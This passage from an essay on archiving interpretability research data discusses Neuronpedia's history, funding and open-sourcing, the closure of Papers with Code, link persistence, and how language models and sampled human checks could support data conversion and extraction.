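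An archive can enforce a rule more easily than a journal can, because it can run a validator before accepting a file. For interpretability, the most promising order is probably for popular libraries to write the required fields automatically, then for an archive to check them, and only then for journals and auditors to require them. If the fields were required before libraries wrote them, researchers would have to fill in by hand what a program could have saved.

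### Neuronpedia's history and funding

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recalls that it soon became a role-playing game in which people wrote descriptions of neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Because the game served only one research question, the team closed it in early 2024 and concentrated on tools for researchers.

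In March 2025 the team released the website's code and more than four terabytes of data covering 11 models. The database schema had been changing significantly "from week to week", so the team paused most major changes for two months to tidy and document the code. Lin promised to be more careful with future changes because other people's copies of the site would now depend on the schema. Users rarely see this part of standardising, which took two months that the team could have spent on new features.

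In the announcement, Lin thanks three grant-makers, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, also accepts donations through a non-profit called Ashgro. Its donation page lists one donor, David Chanin, who works on SAELens, but doesn't give a budget or staff count. Neuronpedia's users therefore can't see when its money is due to run out, whereas the Gene Ontology's users can because its grants are public. Thousands of attribution graphs and millions of feature labels depend on Neuronpedia.

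### When a host closes

Papers with Code was a website that linked machine learning papers to their code and ranked models on standard tests. Coursera reports that it had more than 1,500 leaderboards and closed in July 2025, though its data remained public. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), its owner, Meta, shut it down, and its address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face. Codesota wants to succeed the site, so it has an interest in stressing the loss. Still, readers who follow a paper's link to one of those leaderboards now reach the wrong page.

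Microscope had a similar weakness from the start. The site aimed to provide "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term study (quoted in The Next Web, 2020). In its announcement, OpenAI promised more models and techniques but gave no plan for keeping the links working if the company lost interest.

Neuronpedia is better prepared, because anyone can copy its code and data under a permissive licence and run the site elsewhere. A copy would preserve identifiers such as gemma-2-2b/17-gemmascope-res-16k/8460, but not links that begin with Neuronpedia's web address. A record should therefore store the identifier separately from the address, and include the label and the feature's direction in case neither the identifier nor the address can be looked up. An independent archive could also keep dated copies of the whole database, as the Gene Ontology does with its releases. That would cost far less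 than running the website, since an archive doesn't need to keep models loaded for experiments.

### What language models could take over

Much of the upkeep is conversion, and ordinary programs can do most of it. Language models are good at writing these programs, but people still have to check the conversion rules. For example, if an answer has no numeric score, one of Every Eval Ever's converters gives it a score of 0 and marks it as incorrect. The resulting file is valid, but readers can't tell a missing score from a wrong answer. A converter for interventions could similarly record an experiment that nobody ran as one that had no effect.

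Findings extracted from papers are harder to check. Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, is reviving Papers with Code with AI agents that read papers and build the leaderboards. On Hacker News, Niels described checking the results personally for now, but gave no error rate. One person can't keep this up for long, since checking 200,000 results at one minute each would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

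Checking a random sample is more realistic. If 1% of the extracted results were wrong, the probability of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An error-free sample of 300 entries would therefore be good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, though a collection of 200,000 could still contain up to 2,000 errors. The archive should publish the sample size and the number of errors found, and mark whether a person has checked each entry, as the Gene Ontology does with its electronic annotations.

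Accuracy is harder to define for labels and evidence tags because choosing them requires judgement. Gene Ontology curators often chose different but correct terms for the same paper, so a language model that disagrees with a human curator may also be correct. A fair test would have experts judge annotations without knowing whether a person or a model made them, and would count separately the errors that only specialists notice.
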